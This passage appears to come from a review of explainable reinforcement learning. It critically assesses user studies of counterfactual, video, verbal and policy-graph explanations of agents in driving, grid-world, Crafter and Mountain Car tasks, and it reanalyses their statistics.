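The percentages are consistent with groups of 30 people, with each group giving 270 answers to each question. If the groups were that size, the first group identified one more action than the second (115 against 114) and corrected four fewer failures (46 against 50).

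Showing people the remedy therefore did not detectably improve their skill more than pointing out the action did. The study could not test whether either explanation was better than none, because every participant received one.

The study could also easily have missed a modest benefit like the five-point gain in the RACCER study, which had twice as many people. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 points worse with the remedy to 9 points better for identifying the action, and from 8 points worse to 5 better for correcting the failure. Answers from the same person are related, so the true intervals are probably wider, but a large benefit is still unlikely.

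### How strong is the evidence of extra confidence?

At the end, participants rated seven qualities of the explanations from 1 to 5, and whether the explanations had made them more confident in their understanding of the agent's behavior. The group that saw remedies gave higher ratings on all eight questions. The differences were significant for detail (p = 0.0085), confidence (p = 0.0342), usefulness (p = 0.0348) and actionability (p = 0.0465). The difference in satisfaction was just short of significance (p = 0.0502), and the difference in trustworthiness was not significant (p = 0.1115).

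Two of these ratings are accurate, since an explanation that includes a remedy does contain more detail and is easier to act on. But the test scores don't support the ratings for usefulness and confidence.

But the evidence for higher confidence is weak. The tests were one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would put the p-value for confidence at about 0.07. The paper reports no correction for testing eight ratings. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.00625, and none of the eight ratings meets that threshold.

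A single rating at the end also can't show whether people were sure of their wrong answers, which would take a confidence rating for each answer. The rating question was about the agent's behavior, while the test was about how to prevent crashes, and nobody had to predict what the agent would do. The remedies came from replays that didn't use the agent's policy, so they gave people little reason to feel they understood the agent better. In that sense the extra confidence, if real, was unearned regardless of the test scores.

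### What the earlier experiments found

Gajcin and Dusparic present their result as matching the 2023 experiments by Celar and Byrne, which they cite as evidence that counterfactuals give people false confidence in their predictions. But confidence did not differ significantly between counterfactual and causal explanations in any of Celar and Byrne's four experiments, which had 720 participants in total. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, then predicted a program's decision in 16 new cases and rated their confidence each time. In the first experiment, they preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones but did not predict more accurately or feel more confident with them (p = 0.34 for confidence). Byrne's 2024 talk *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* describes the mismatch as between accuracy and people's preferences.

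People were more confident when the subject was familiar. Some participants judged an app about alcohol and driving, and others judged a chemical-safety app that used the same cases under technical names. In the first experiment the extra confidence was justified, because people predicted 66% of decisions correctly in the familiar domain and 56% in the unfamiliar one. For the third experiment, with 184 people, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. Accuracy in the familiar domain fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy in the unfamiliar one was 52%. People were still more confident in the familiar domain. They apparently predicted what a sensible app would decide and ignored this app's earlier decisions.

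People who judge a driving agent by their own knowledge of driving run a similar risk. But this risk cannot explain the difference between the groups in the highway study, because both judged the same kind of crash.

In the 2022 drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without. Counterfactual explanations averaged 27.8 on the summed satisfaction scale and causal ones 22.8, while a control group told only the outcome averaged 25.9. Trust scores followed the same order, at 26.2 for counterfactual explanations, 23.1 for the control group and 20.2 for causal explanations. Only the differences between counterfactual and causal explanations were significant. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals improved accuracy slightly without clearly raising satisfaction or trust, which is nearly the opposite of unearned confidence. Without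 the control group, the study would have shown only that people preferred one of two explanations that worked about equally well.

A closer precedent is a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. According to Warren and colleagues, people who saw contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the app than the control group did, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

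### Why might the remedy not have helped?

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex for people without expertise, and they hope to repeat the test with experts. Participants had to connect several states and actions with an outcome, whereas earlier studies had shown one state at a time. But both groups had to follow the same chains of events, so overload explains the low scores in both groups better than it explains why the remedy added nothing. Overload would also explain the second result if it made participants ignore or forget the remedy.

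Difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for the identification scores. Guessing among five past actions would be right 20% of the time, and both groups scored about 42%, so they had some skill and plenty of room to improve. The correction scores are harder to interpret. Both groups scored below the 25% expected from guessing if participants only had to choose among the four actions the agent had not taken, but guessing would succeed only 5% of the time if they also had to pick the right moment.

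The scoring may also have marked some working remedies as wrong. The researchers tried to choose test crashes that only one alternative sequence would have prevented. If they relied on ACTER to check this, they may have missed other sequences that would also have worked, because its search tries only a few hundred of the 3,124 possibilities.

Another possibility is that the remedies were too specific to apply to new crashes. Moving right can prevent one crash but cause another, depending on where the other cars are, so ten such examples do not give people a general rule. Quantities such as distance and speed may have made this worse. In the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, people improved with practice on yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had eaten, but not on quantities such as body weight.

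An experiment on loan decisions supports the idea that people need to know the range over which a remedy works. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people either a single counterfactual value, such as an income of $854, or a range of values that would also get the loan approved. People who saw ranges averaged 9.24 out of 12 on questions about the system, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. They also chose the more confident answer more often, 2.17 times out of 4 compared with 1.31. Both differences were clearly significant after correction for eight tests, so confidence rose along with performance. However, participants could see an explanation while they answered, so the test partly measured reading, whereas the highway participants had to apply what they remembered. A version of ACTER could also give ranges,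 for example by stating that slowing down at any of the last three steps would have prevented the crash.

People may also be able to work out the remedy themselves once an action is pointed out. If the agent sped up just before hitting the car in front, few people need to be told that it should have slowed down. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, found a similar result in a task where participants advised rejected internship applicants on which courses to take before reapplying. Some participants saw a counterfactual, and others saw only a list of the factors that had counted most in the decision. Applicants in both groups succeeded about equally often. When the timetable made the suggested courses slow to complete, counterfactuals led to later acceptances, because most people who saw them focused on success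 more than speed. Even so, participants liked the plain lists least.

In another experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues found that showing two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than the plain list. ACTER can also offer several remedies, but the highway study did not compare seeing one with seeing several. It also did not vary the time between the decisive action and the crash, which would have tested the overload explanation directly. If long chains are the problem, the remedy should help most when the agent's last action was the mistake.

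## Alternative futures shown as video

ACTER's replays show how a driving agent could have avoided a crash. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) built COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), which instead shows how the agent itself would have continued after a different choice. COViz forces the agent to take an action it rejected, returns control to the agent's policy, and shows the result on video alongside what really happened.

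### One forced action, then the agent's own policy

The agent drives on a simulated highway with the same five actions as in the ACTER study. At each step of 200 drives, the software saves the simulation and forces the agent to take its second-best action. The policy then takes over again, and the software records the seven states that follow the decision. The software then restores the saved simulation and continues the drive with the agent's preferred action, so each step has two futures of equal length.

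Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because they assumed it was the most likely alternative. They used seven steps because fewer would give the two futures too little time to diverge, and more would give later decisions too much influence.

To decide which moments to show, they compare where the two futures end:

Im(s) = |V(end of the chosen future) − V(end of the alternative future)|,

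where V is the agent's own estimate of a state's value. Suppose the agent moves right when its second choice was to speed up. If the two futures end in states worth 21 and 15 points, the moment scores 6. The four highest-scoring moments represent the agent, and any two of the clips can share at most five states.

The HIGHLIGHTS score, which compares action values at the moment of the decision, worked badly here. It picked moments when the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two futures looked almost identical. For example, if an agent strongly favors the right lane, leaving it creates a large gap in action values, but the agent goes straight back and the two futures barely differ seven steps later.

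Both futures play in the same clip. The agent is a green car, and a red rectangle marks where it would have been. The rectangle starts on top of the car and moves away as the futures diverge.

### Twice as many correct answers with video and bars

Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards.

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-most lane | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
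| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and then said which of two rewards the agent prioritized, such as high speed or changing lanes. They could look at the explanations again while answering, so the test partly measured how well they could read the explanations.

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies comparing COViz, reward decomposition (the bar charts of expected reward from the Pac-Man and highway studies), and the two combined. In the first study, each group saw one type of explanation, except for a control group that saw clips without any. The researchers recruited 147 people for this study through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 115 after attention and speed checks, with 27 to 31 in each group. In the second study, 49 people each saw all three types of explanation, with a different agent for each type.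 Where a cell in the table below has two ratings, the first comes from the first study.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction (of 7) | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | | 5.40 | |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90, 5.16 | 4.04, 3.93 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% | 5.06, 5.06 | 3.80, 4.02 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29, 5.04 | 4.03, 3.83 |

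In both studies, people did significantly better with COViz and reward decomposition together than with either alone (p < 0.001). In the first study, they also did better with the combination than with clips only (p = 0.002). COViz alone and reward decomposition alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). The paper reports no test of COViz alone against clips only, so COViz's 11-point lead in the first study may be due to chance.

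In the second study, the combination always came last, so participants had more practice by then. But the scores closely match those from the first study, where nobody saw more than one type of explanation, so practice probably made little difference.

Whether these scores beat guessing depends on how many answers people could choose from. With two answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only the combined explanations would beat it. Amitai and colleagues write that each explanation alone also beat guessing, which implies that chance was below 50%. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used the same reward values for three of its highway agents and asked nearly the same question, and it also let people answer that the agent had no preference. If the COViz studies offered that third answer too, guessing would be right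 33% of the time. The control group would then have learned almost nothing from the clips, and COViz alone would have raised scores to seven to nine points above chance.

Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with moments drawn at random from the agents' drives. All the explanations helped about equally when the moment was informative, but only the combination helped participants do better than guessing when it was not. Some of COViz's benefit therefore comes from choosing informative moments.

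### What the bars and the video each supply

A video shows the outcome of the agent's choice but not the reason for it. If a car moves into the right-most lane, it might be rewarded for being in that lane or just for changing lanes. The bars distinguish these reasons because they show how much the agent expects to earn from each reward. But they show only totals, so a small reward that the agent collects often can produce a taller bar than a large one it rarely gets. The video shows what the agent will be doing while it earns those rewards. One participant wrote that the two explanations were much more confusing separately than together.

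The results for individual agents fit this account. The paper reports the largest gain for Agent 1, which it describes as valuing lane changes most and the right-most lane second. However, its reward table gives that order for Agent 3 and the opposite order for Agent 1. With either order, the gain was largest for an agent whose two main goals are hard to tell apart by watching it.

However, according to the paper's description of the materials, the combination showed bars for both the chosen and rejected actions, while reward decomposition alone showed them only for the chosen action. Being able to compare the two sets of bars may explain part of the improvement. A group that saw both sets without the video would have shown how much the video added.

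Combining explanations also helped in an earlier strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, where only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The successful combination included bars in both studies.

### People ranked the most useful explanation last

The extra information made people more accurate, but satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. In the ACTER study, by contrast, confidence seemed to rise while accuracy stayed the same.

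But confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the first study, people who saw COViz rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 and got 42% of the answers right, while those who saw the combination rated theirs at 4.03 and got 64% right.

When participants in the second study ranked the three explanations, 28 of the 49 put COViz first, although it had the lowest score. The combination had the highest score, and 26 people put it last. Amitai and colleagues suspect the combination caused mental overload, and one participant called it too confusing. The researchers propose showing the information in stages and letting people decide how much to see at once.

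### Which alternative, and at which moment?

Amitai and colleagues point out that forcing a single action may not be enough when actions are continuous, such as small turns of a steering wheel. One deviation often has a negligible effect, or the agent quickly reverses it, so they suggest forcing a whole sequence. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes sequences, but it looks for ones with better outcomes, so like ACTER it shows what the agent should have done.

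The user can also choose the alternative. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the user proposes an action or a sequence of actions and the agent's policy continues from there. The method also trains separate predictors for each type of reward, so it combines the two kinds of information that worked best in the COViz studies.

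*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose which moments to see. They use drop-down menus to request clips, such as those in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. In a test with 40 recruits, people matched requests to clips or descriptions correctly about 90% of the time on four of six questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking conditions that applied to the whole clip. The system retrieves only what the agent has done, so it cannot show the result of a rejected action.

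*Know your Trajectory* (2025) selects whole runs automatically and compares them with alternatives. In Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, every alternative took longer than the run selected using the paper's preferred score. When the run was selected using the gap in action values instead, several alternatives were faster. The paper calls the resulting explanation confusing or incorrect. But for someone checking an agent, a faster alternative is valuable because it reveals that the agent chose poorly. A method that selects only runs where every deviation does worse will show the agent at its best.

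All these comparisons require a way to generate the future that did not happen. COViz reloads a simulator to do this, while *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains world models to predict that future from what did happen.

### Steering the agent into unfamiliar places

COViz starts from situations the agent meets in its normal runs, which may reveal little about how it will behave after deployment, when conditions change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a workshop and posted online in January 2022, addresses this problem.

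The agent moves through a grid of four connected rooms and tries to reach a goal. If it always starts in the top-left room during training, it may never enter some of the others, in which case no clips from training will show what it does there.

Frost and colleagues' method runs the agent as usual, pauses it at a random moment and lets a second policy steer it somewhere else for a fixed number of steps. The agent then regains control, and the viewer watches what it does. They call the new starting points counterfactual states because the agent would not normally go there, though it need not choose a different action in them. The second policy uses ordinary moves, so the agent can always reach these states, as with RACCER.

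Since nobody knows where the agent will start after deployment, the second policy is meant to cover all reachable squares evenly. The researchers could program it by hand in this small grid. They expect the method to help when the agent starts somewhere new or when the rules change in only a few places. It is unlikely to help if the new starting point was unreachable in training or if the rules change everywhere.

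In the test, Mechanical Turk workers watched ten clips and then answered ten questions. Some saw random clips, some saw "critical" clips containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and some saw clips from unfamiliar states.

| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real behavior | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
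| Unfamiliar states | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

In the first task, participants saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed and chose among three videos of what happened next. One showed the agent's real behavior. The other two came from hand-written policies, one that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. Participants who saw the clips from unfamiliar states chose significantly better, but hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

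Most of the improvement therefore came from viewers not being misled. The random and critical clips showed the agent usually reaching its goal, but never in the test room. Viewers presumably concluded that it would succeed there too and picked the video of success. Frost and colleagues report that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. The group that saw unfamiliar states scored six points higher, but the difference was not significant.

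The design of the test may explain why. One of the two agents succeeded only from the top-left room, and the other only from the bottom-right. The random and critical clips all started in the top-left room, so they mostly showed the first agent succeeding and the second failing. If the questions covered the four rooms equally, a viewer who expected each agent to get the same result from every room would be right 25% of the time for the first agent and 75% for the second, or 50% overall. In the first task, the same assumption almost always led to the wrong video. The random and critical clips were therefore less misleading in the second task, which left less room for improvement.

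The groups were also so small that a difference of less than about eight points would not have reached significance, even if everyone in them had been equally skilled. If the questions did cover the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers, who would have more time to learn how such agents behave.

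### A neural network in place of the reader

Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, used pairs of futures to explain rewards instead of policies. When a reward is hard to write down, researchers can train a program to infer it from human demonstrations or preferences. The learned reward function may be wrong, and an agent trained on it will pursue the wrong thing. Wehner and colleagues want to help people detect such errors.

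Their explanation shows two short paths from the same state, each with the average reward the learned function assigns it. In their example, a car that drives straight gets 4 points and one that swerves gets 2, which suggests the function penalizes swerving or getting close to the next lane.

The software scores each pair on six criteria. The two paths should differ in reward, which the paper calls validity, but otherwise resemble each other. They should be short and start where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others. The alternative should earn a high reward, as the path of an agent trained on that reward function would, and each pair should differ from the pairs already shown. A tree search that optimizes a weighted sum of these criteria takes about 15 seconds per pair. A simpler method, which deviates from the original path three times and then follows the agent's policy, takes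 about 5 seconds.

The test environment was a grid representing a burning building with seven people to rescue. Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network rather than on people. They trained the network on 800 pairs of paths and measured how well it predicted the rewards of new paths and the difference in reward between the two paths of a pair. It learned most from the tree search's pairs, less from the simpler method's and much less from random pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the real rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation.

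Neural networks used in place of human readers can show that the explanations contain usable information, and they allow comparisons too large for a user study. To find out which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights and trained ten networks for each set, with 800 pairs per network. The difference in reward mattered most, while giving more weight to short paths had little effect or a negative one.

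People probably would not learn in the same way. Participants in the COViz studies saw four scenarios per agent, not 800. The network also received 46 measurements of each path instead of watching it, and the researchers chose those measurements because the reward might depend on them. The longer version of *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* lists them, including how many people the agent saved and how often it moved toward the nearest person. Human viewers would have to work out what to look at. But they know what a fire is and why someone would rescue others, so they might notice things the network missed. So a low score for the network does not prove that an explanation would fail with people.

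The network also lacks the weaknesses that affected the human participants: assuming that an agent that succeeds in one room will succeed in the next, and being overloaded by a second chart. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that short paths are unimportant, since people can consider only a few features at once. They also propose tuning the weights to each user by testing many sets, which is easy with a network but would exhaust a person. They did not train a network on the same paths unpaired, so the experiment does not show that the contrast itself helped even the network.

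*CRED* (2026) shows that researchers can run this general kind of test with people. Participants saw pairs of simulated robot paths, drawn as arrows, and picked the path they preferred in each pair. Software inferred a reward function from their choices, and the researchers measured how well it correlated with the true one. Participants also reported that the pairs CRED selected took less mental effort to judge than those from the other methods. To test the explanations by Wehner and colleagues, researchers would instead have people do the learning, by showing them pairs of paths with their rewards and asking them to predict the rewards of new paths.

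## Explanations in words and in policy graphs

COViz shows two futures on video, but the viewer has to work out why the agent preferred one. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains the reason in a sentence. A user who expected a different action asks "Why not?", and the answer describes what the agent would have encountered on the other path. The researchers first posted the method in 2022, and the 2025 version adds a second user study in a more complex game.

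### One predictor for each source of reward

If an agent avoids a route because of some stairs, its action values show that the route is worth less, but not that the stairs are the reason. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore train extra networks alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. These influence predictors learn from the agent's recorded steps and don't affect its training. The predictor for source c learns

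U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a strength. The maximum means that the predictor assumes the agent will head straight for the source, so the value reflects how close an obstacle is and not how likely the agent is to hit it.

In the first study, γ was 0.5 and the agent lost 1 point for hitting a dangerous obstacle. The influence of an obstacle was therefore 1 if the agent could hit it with its next action, 0.5 if it would take two actions, and 0.25 if it would take three.

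In one of the paper's examples, the agent goes up to reach a green goal, and the user asks why it did not go down. The software simulates both paths and averages each influence along them. If the squares on the lower path are three, two, one and two actions from a blue obstacle, and those on the upper path are three, four, five and five actions away, the obstacle's average influence is 0.56 on the lower path and 0.13 on the upper path. The software then uses a template to explain that the lower path passes through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

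Unlike reward decomposition, influence predictors work with any agent design if someone records the agent's steps during training. But the agent never uses the predictors, so they can be wrong about it, as can the causal graphs for StarCraft II. The action favored by the combined predictors matched the agent's in 72% of cases. Agreement rose to 83% in the parts of the room where an influence was at least 0.1, which made up at least a fifth of the room.

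### Which shape is dangerous?

The 81 participants in the first study did not know which colored shapes in the room were dangerous. For each of three layouts, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down. Their first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers chose the dangerous shape after seeing that prediction. The shape stayed dangerous in the other two layouts.

After each prediction, all four groups saw the agent's path. Three also saw an explanation, which was a contrasting sentence, a heat map of the agent's values, or the average value of each path.

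| Explanation | Both later predictions correct | Called it useful | Used its kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentence | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% | 71% |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% | 21% |
| Average values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% | 28% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | | |

Guessing would get both predictions right 25% of the time. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant, and only narrowly, with p ≈ 0.04 in an exact test on these counts before correcting for comparisons among several groups. An earlier version of the paper described people who read the sentences as five times as likely to get both predictions right. That figure was an odds ratio; 86% is about 1.6 times 55%. The 2025 version no longer includes it.

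The sentence also named the dangerous shape, which was the one fact participants needed. People with the heat map or the average values had to infer it. A label reading "blue is dangerous" might have worked just as well without a contrast between paths.

The last column of the table comes from the reasons people wrote for their predictions. Most people who had read the sentences mentioned objects or safety, while the other groups relied more on what the agent had done before. Among people in the sentence group who used the information in the sentences, 85% got both predictions right, almost the same as in the whole group. The written reasons therefore show what people paid attention to, but not that it made their predictions more accurate.

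Participants rated the sentences as more understandable, complete and satisfying than the heat maps, but did not trust them more. The paper reports no significant advantage in ratings for the sentences over no explanation.

### A game in disguise

The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The agent, which participants knew as Jade, had to gather materials and build tools to dig up a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked different achievements and dangers. The explanations listed the strongest influences during an action and the five steps after it.

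In the paper's example, Jade gets wood from a sparse forest. The explanation lists Jade's next priorities as building a table, building a stone pickaxe and getting stones. It also covers the dense forest, where Jade would have had to think about its health, dangerous zombies and a wooden pickaxe.

To keep people from relying on their knowledge of Minecraft, the researchers changed the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies looked like ducks. The 96 participants predicted one of the agent's choices, saw their group's explanation, and then predicted what the agent would do or avoid later. They also ranked the factors that had mattered in the first choice.

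| Explanation | First prediction correct | Later prediction correct | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentences | 41% | 72% | 1.19 |
| Agent's values | 28% | 28% | 3.09 |
| None | 38% | 34% | 3.63 |

The sentences helped (p ≈ 0.001 for the difference between groups in the later prediction). But they listed the agent's next priorities, and the test was to predict what the agent would do next, with the strongest influence as the right answer. People in the second group read only that wood from the sparse forest was worth 6.99 and wood from the dense forest 5.59. Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers could not help anyone predict later actions. As with distal explanations, people who read the sentences may have learned only what comes next.

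Some comments support this reading. One participant who answered every question correctly still wrote that Jade's motivation made no sense because the goal was unknown. Others made up stories to fill the gaps, including one about "evil robot ducks".

The abstract describes the explanations as more satisfying and useful, but only one rating differed significantly in this study. The paper reports that people found the sentences more detailed than the values, but the sentences averaged 3.33 and the values 4.06. In the first study, a higher number was better. If that was also true in the second study, people preferred the values on this point. If the scale was reversed, both groups leaned toward disagreeing that there was enough detail.

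### A policy drawn as a graph

Explaining one choice in a sentence leaves the rest of the agent's behavior unexplained. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) condenses the whole policy into a graph. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) then added counterfactuals.

The software records up to 500 steps of the agent's behavior and uses a decision tree to group similar states. Each group becomes a node, and arrows show which actions the agent takes there, how often, and where they lead. Cutting the tree at different heights gives larger or smaller graphs. The software chooses the height with the lowest total of

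value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes.

Value error measures how poorly the graph reproduces the agent's estimates of how good its situations are. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action within a node, and it rises as the actions become more mixed. If α were 0.05, adding four nodes would be worthwhile only if it lowered the other two terms by more than 0.2 in total.

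Users supply short phrases, such as "on the left slope", and the software labels each node with the phrases that apply to enough of its states. Labels for nodes with mixed states can be vague. One label for an agent balancing a pole on a cart describes the cart as moving left or right and being on the left or in the middle.

The software marks as critical the tenth of the nodes where the agent is most certain of its action. It forces a different action at these nodes, as COViz does, but gives the user two numbers rather than a video: how many steps the agent would need to finish, and how likely it would be to fail.

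Mountain Car shows why such a graph might help. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. The agent backs up the left slope to gain momentum. At one node high on that slope, the agent always stops accelerating, and the graph gives 47 steps to the finish and a 0% chance of failure. A user could ask what would happen if the agent accelerated there instead, and compare the numbers.

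### Reading the next action off the graph

The first CAPS study, with 163 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, did not test the counterfactuals. Each person saw one still scene from Mountain Car and, except in the control condition, one of three graphs. They picked the node that matched the scene, then the agent's most likely next action.

| Graph | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
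| None | | 3% | |
| Nodes without labels | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Nodes with pictures | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS, nodes with words | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS was significantly better than every alternative. According to the abstracts of both papers, people interpreted policies accurately 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method, but the figures in the detailed results of the 2023 paper are 70% and 16%. McCalmon and colleagues published the 80% and 10% figures in 2022, before the counterfactual part existed, so they are not evidence that counterfactuals help.

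In the control condition, only one person in 33 chose the right action, although random guessing among the three actions would be right a third of the time. The researchers had picked Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, and most people evidently expected the wrong action.

Participants could use the graph while answering, and they learned the correct node before choosing the action, so they only had to read the most likely action off the arrows. Of the ten people who picked the wrong node on the CAPS graph, eight still got the action right. The study shows that people can read the graph, but it did not test whether they can predict actions in new situations without the graph.

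### Did anyone test the counterfactuals for accuracy?

Liu and colleagues tested the counterfactual part with university students, 51 of whom completed the task for a simple grid world and 44 for Mountain Car. The study had no control condition. Students first rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the graph and answered three questions about the number of steps, the chance of failure and the agent's next action. They could ask up to three "what if" questions only after answering these, and they rated their confidence again at the end.

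The answers to the three questions therefore cannot show any benefit from the counterfactuals. The only later measure of accuracy was whether students correctly judged if the behavior in their own "what if" scenario was optimal. Most did, but they had the relevant graph in front of them, and nobody made the same judgments without the counterfactual information, so the study does not show that counterfactuals made anyone more accurate.

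The evidence on confidence is also weaker than claimed. The abstract reports an increase for 68.2% of users, but the paper's tables show smaller shares.

| Environment | Confidence rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 15 of 51 (29%) | 10 | 26 |
| Mountain Car | 21 of 44 (48%) | 8 | 15 |

In Mountain Car, 68.2% of the 44 people would be 30, nine more than the table shows. Among people whose rating changed, the increases in Mountain Car are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but those in the grid world could easily be (p ≈ 0.4). In the grid world, 22 of the 26 unchanged ratings were already at the maximum.

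Students also saw the graph for the first time between the two confidence ratings, so the graph alone may have raised their confidence. Unlike in the highway-crash study, higher confidence went with better answers. In the grid world, 80% of students whose confidence rose had correctly estimated the number of steps, compared with 40% of those whose confidence fell. Some students may have become more confident because they understood the graph well.

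### What words add to pictures

Words can describe what a still picture leaves out. A node's label can describe a car as "moving left slowly", while a single redrawn frame shows no movement. Liu and colleagues note that terms like "slowly" are subjective and plan to add short video clips. Words can also refer to later tasks and identify an object as a danger or a goal, whereas someone viewing a redrawn Pac-Man frame has to work out whether the agent was fleeing from a ghost or chasing it.

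However, explanations in words can only mention things that someone has thought to name. Experiential Explanations needs a written description of each reward, and CAPS needs phrases from its users. The redrawn Space Invaders frames showed that an agent ignored its own ship, even though nobody had listed the ship as a possible cause. CAPS could hide the same flaw because it adds labels after grouping the states. A node could be labeled "ship on the left" even if the agent can't see its ship.

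There is little evidence on which format people learn more from. The picture-based graph in the CAPS study is the closest comparison, but it also grouped the states differently and did not use altered images. In *From Actions to Words*, 75.5% of participants preferred written summaries of an agent to demonstrations of its behavior, but this preference does not show that they learned more from the summaries. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) found in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policy summaries and written answers to questions about teams of agents improved participants' performance and satisfaction.

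Researchers could also use each format to check the other. If a sentence gives the blue obstacles as the reason the agent went up, they can remove the obstacles and run the agent again. If it still goes up, the obstacles were probably not the reason.

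## A world-model agent that shows the world it expected

Most of the explanations tested on people came from a simulator or from extra models that the agent never used. A world-model agent already predicts how its environment will change, so researchers can also use those predictions to explain its behavior. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, extended such an agent and tested the result on 70 people. Like Experiential Explanations, from the same group, their method responds to a user who wanted the agent to do something else. It shows the user a picture of the situation in which the agent would have done it.

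The intended user can't retrain the agent but can rearrange its surroundings. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot doesn't do what the user expects because of a pallet's color, which the user didn't know mattered. A picture of the same scene with a pallet of another color would show the user what to change.

### Predicting forward

Singh and colleagues started from DreamerV3, an existing design for agents that train their policy on a world model's predictions. At each step t, the agent receives an image xₜ and computes two lists of numbers. One, hₜ, summarizes its history, and the other, zₜ, encodes the current image in light of that history. Together they form the latent state, sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ). The world model has six components:

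| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action, aₜ₋₁ | The updated history, hₜ |
| Encoder | hₜ and the image xₜ | The image code, zₜ |
| Dynamics predictor | hₜ only | ẑₜ, a guess at zₜ made without the image |
| Decoder | hₜ and zₜ | x̂ₜ, a reconstructed picture |
| Reward predictor | hₜ and zₜ | The expected reward |
| Continue predictor | hₜ and zₜ | Whether the run goes on |

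The dynamics predictor makes simulation possible because it can predict the next image code without an image. The software can feed that prediction and a hypothetical action into the sequence model to get the next history, then predict the next image code from that history. It can repeat this for many steps without the agent acting. The decoder can turn any of these predicted states into a picture.

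The forward model learns Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. If the user wanted a different action a′ₜ, the model can predict the state s′ₜ₊₁ that action would have led to. But a user who wanted the agent to use a stove already knows that this would have produced coffee. They need to see s′ₜ, the state in which the agent would have chosen to use the stove.

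### Predicting backward

To generate s′ₜ, Singh and colleagues trained a reverse world model, a second network of the same size that learns Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ). It trains alongside the forward model on the same recorded experience, but in reverse order and without the rewards or end-of-run signals. The software shifts the actions by one place to pair each image with the action that led to it.

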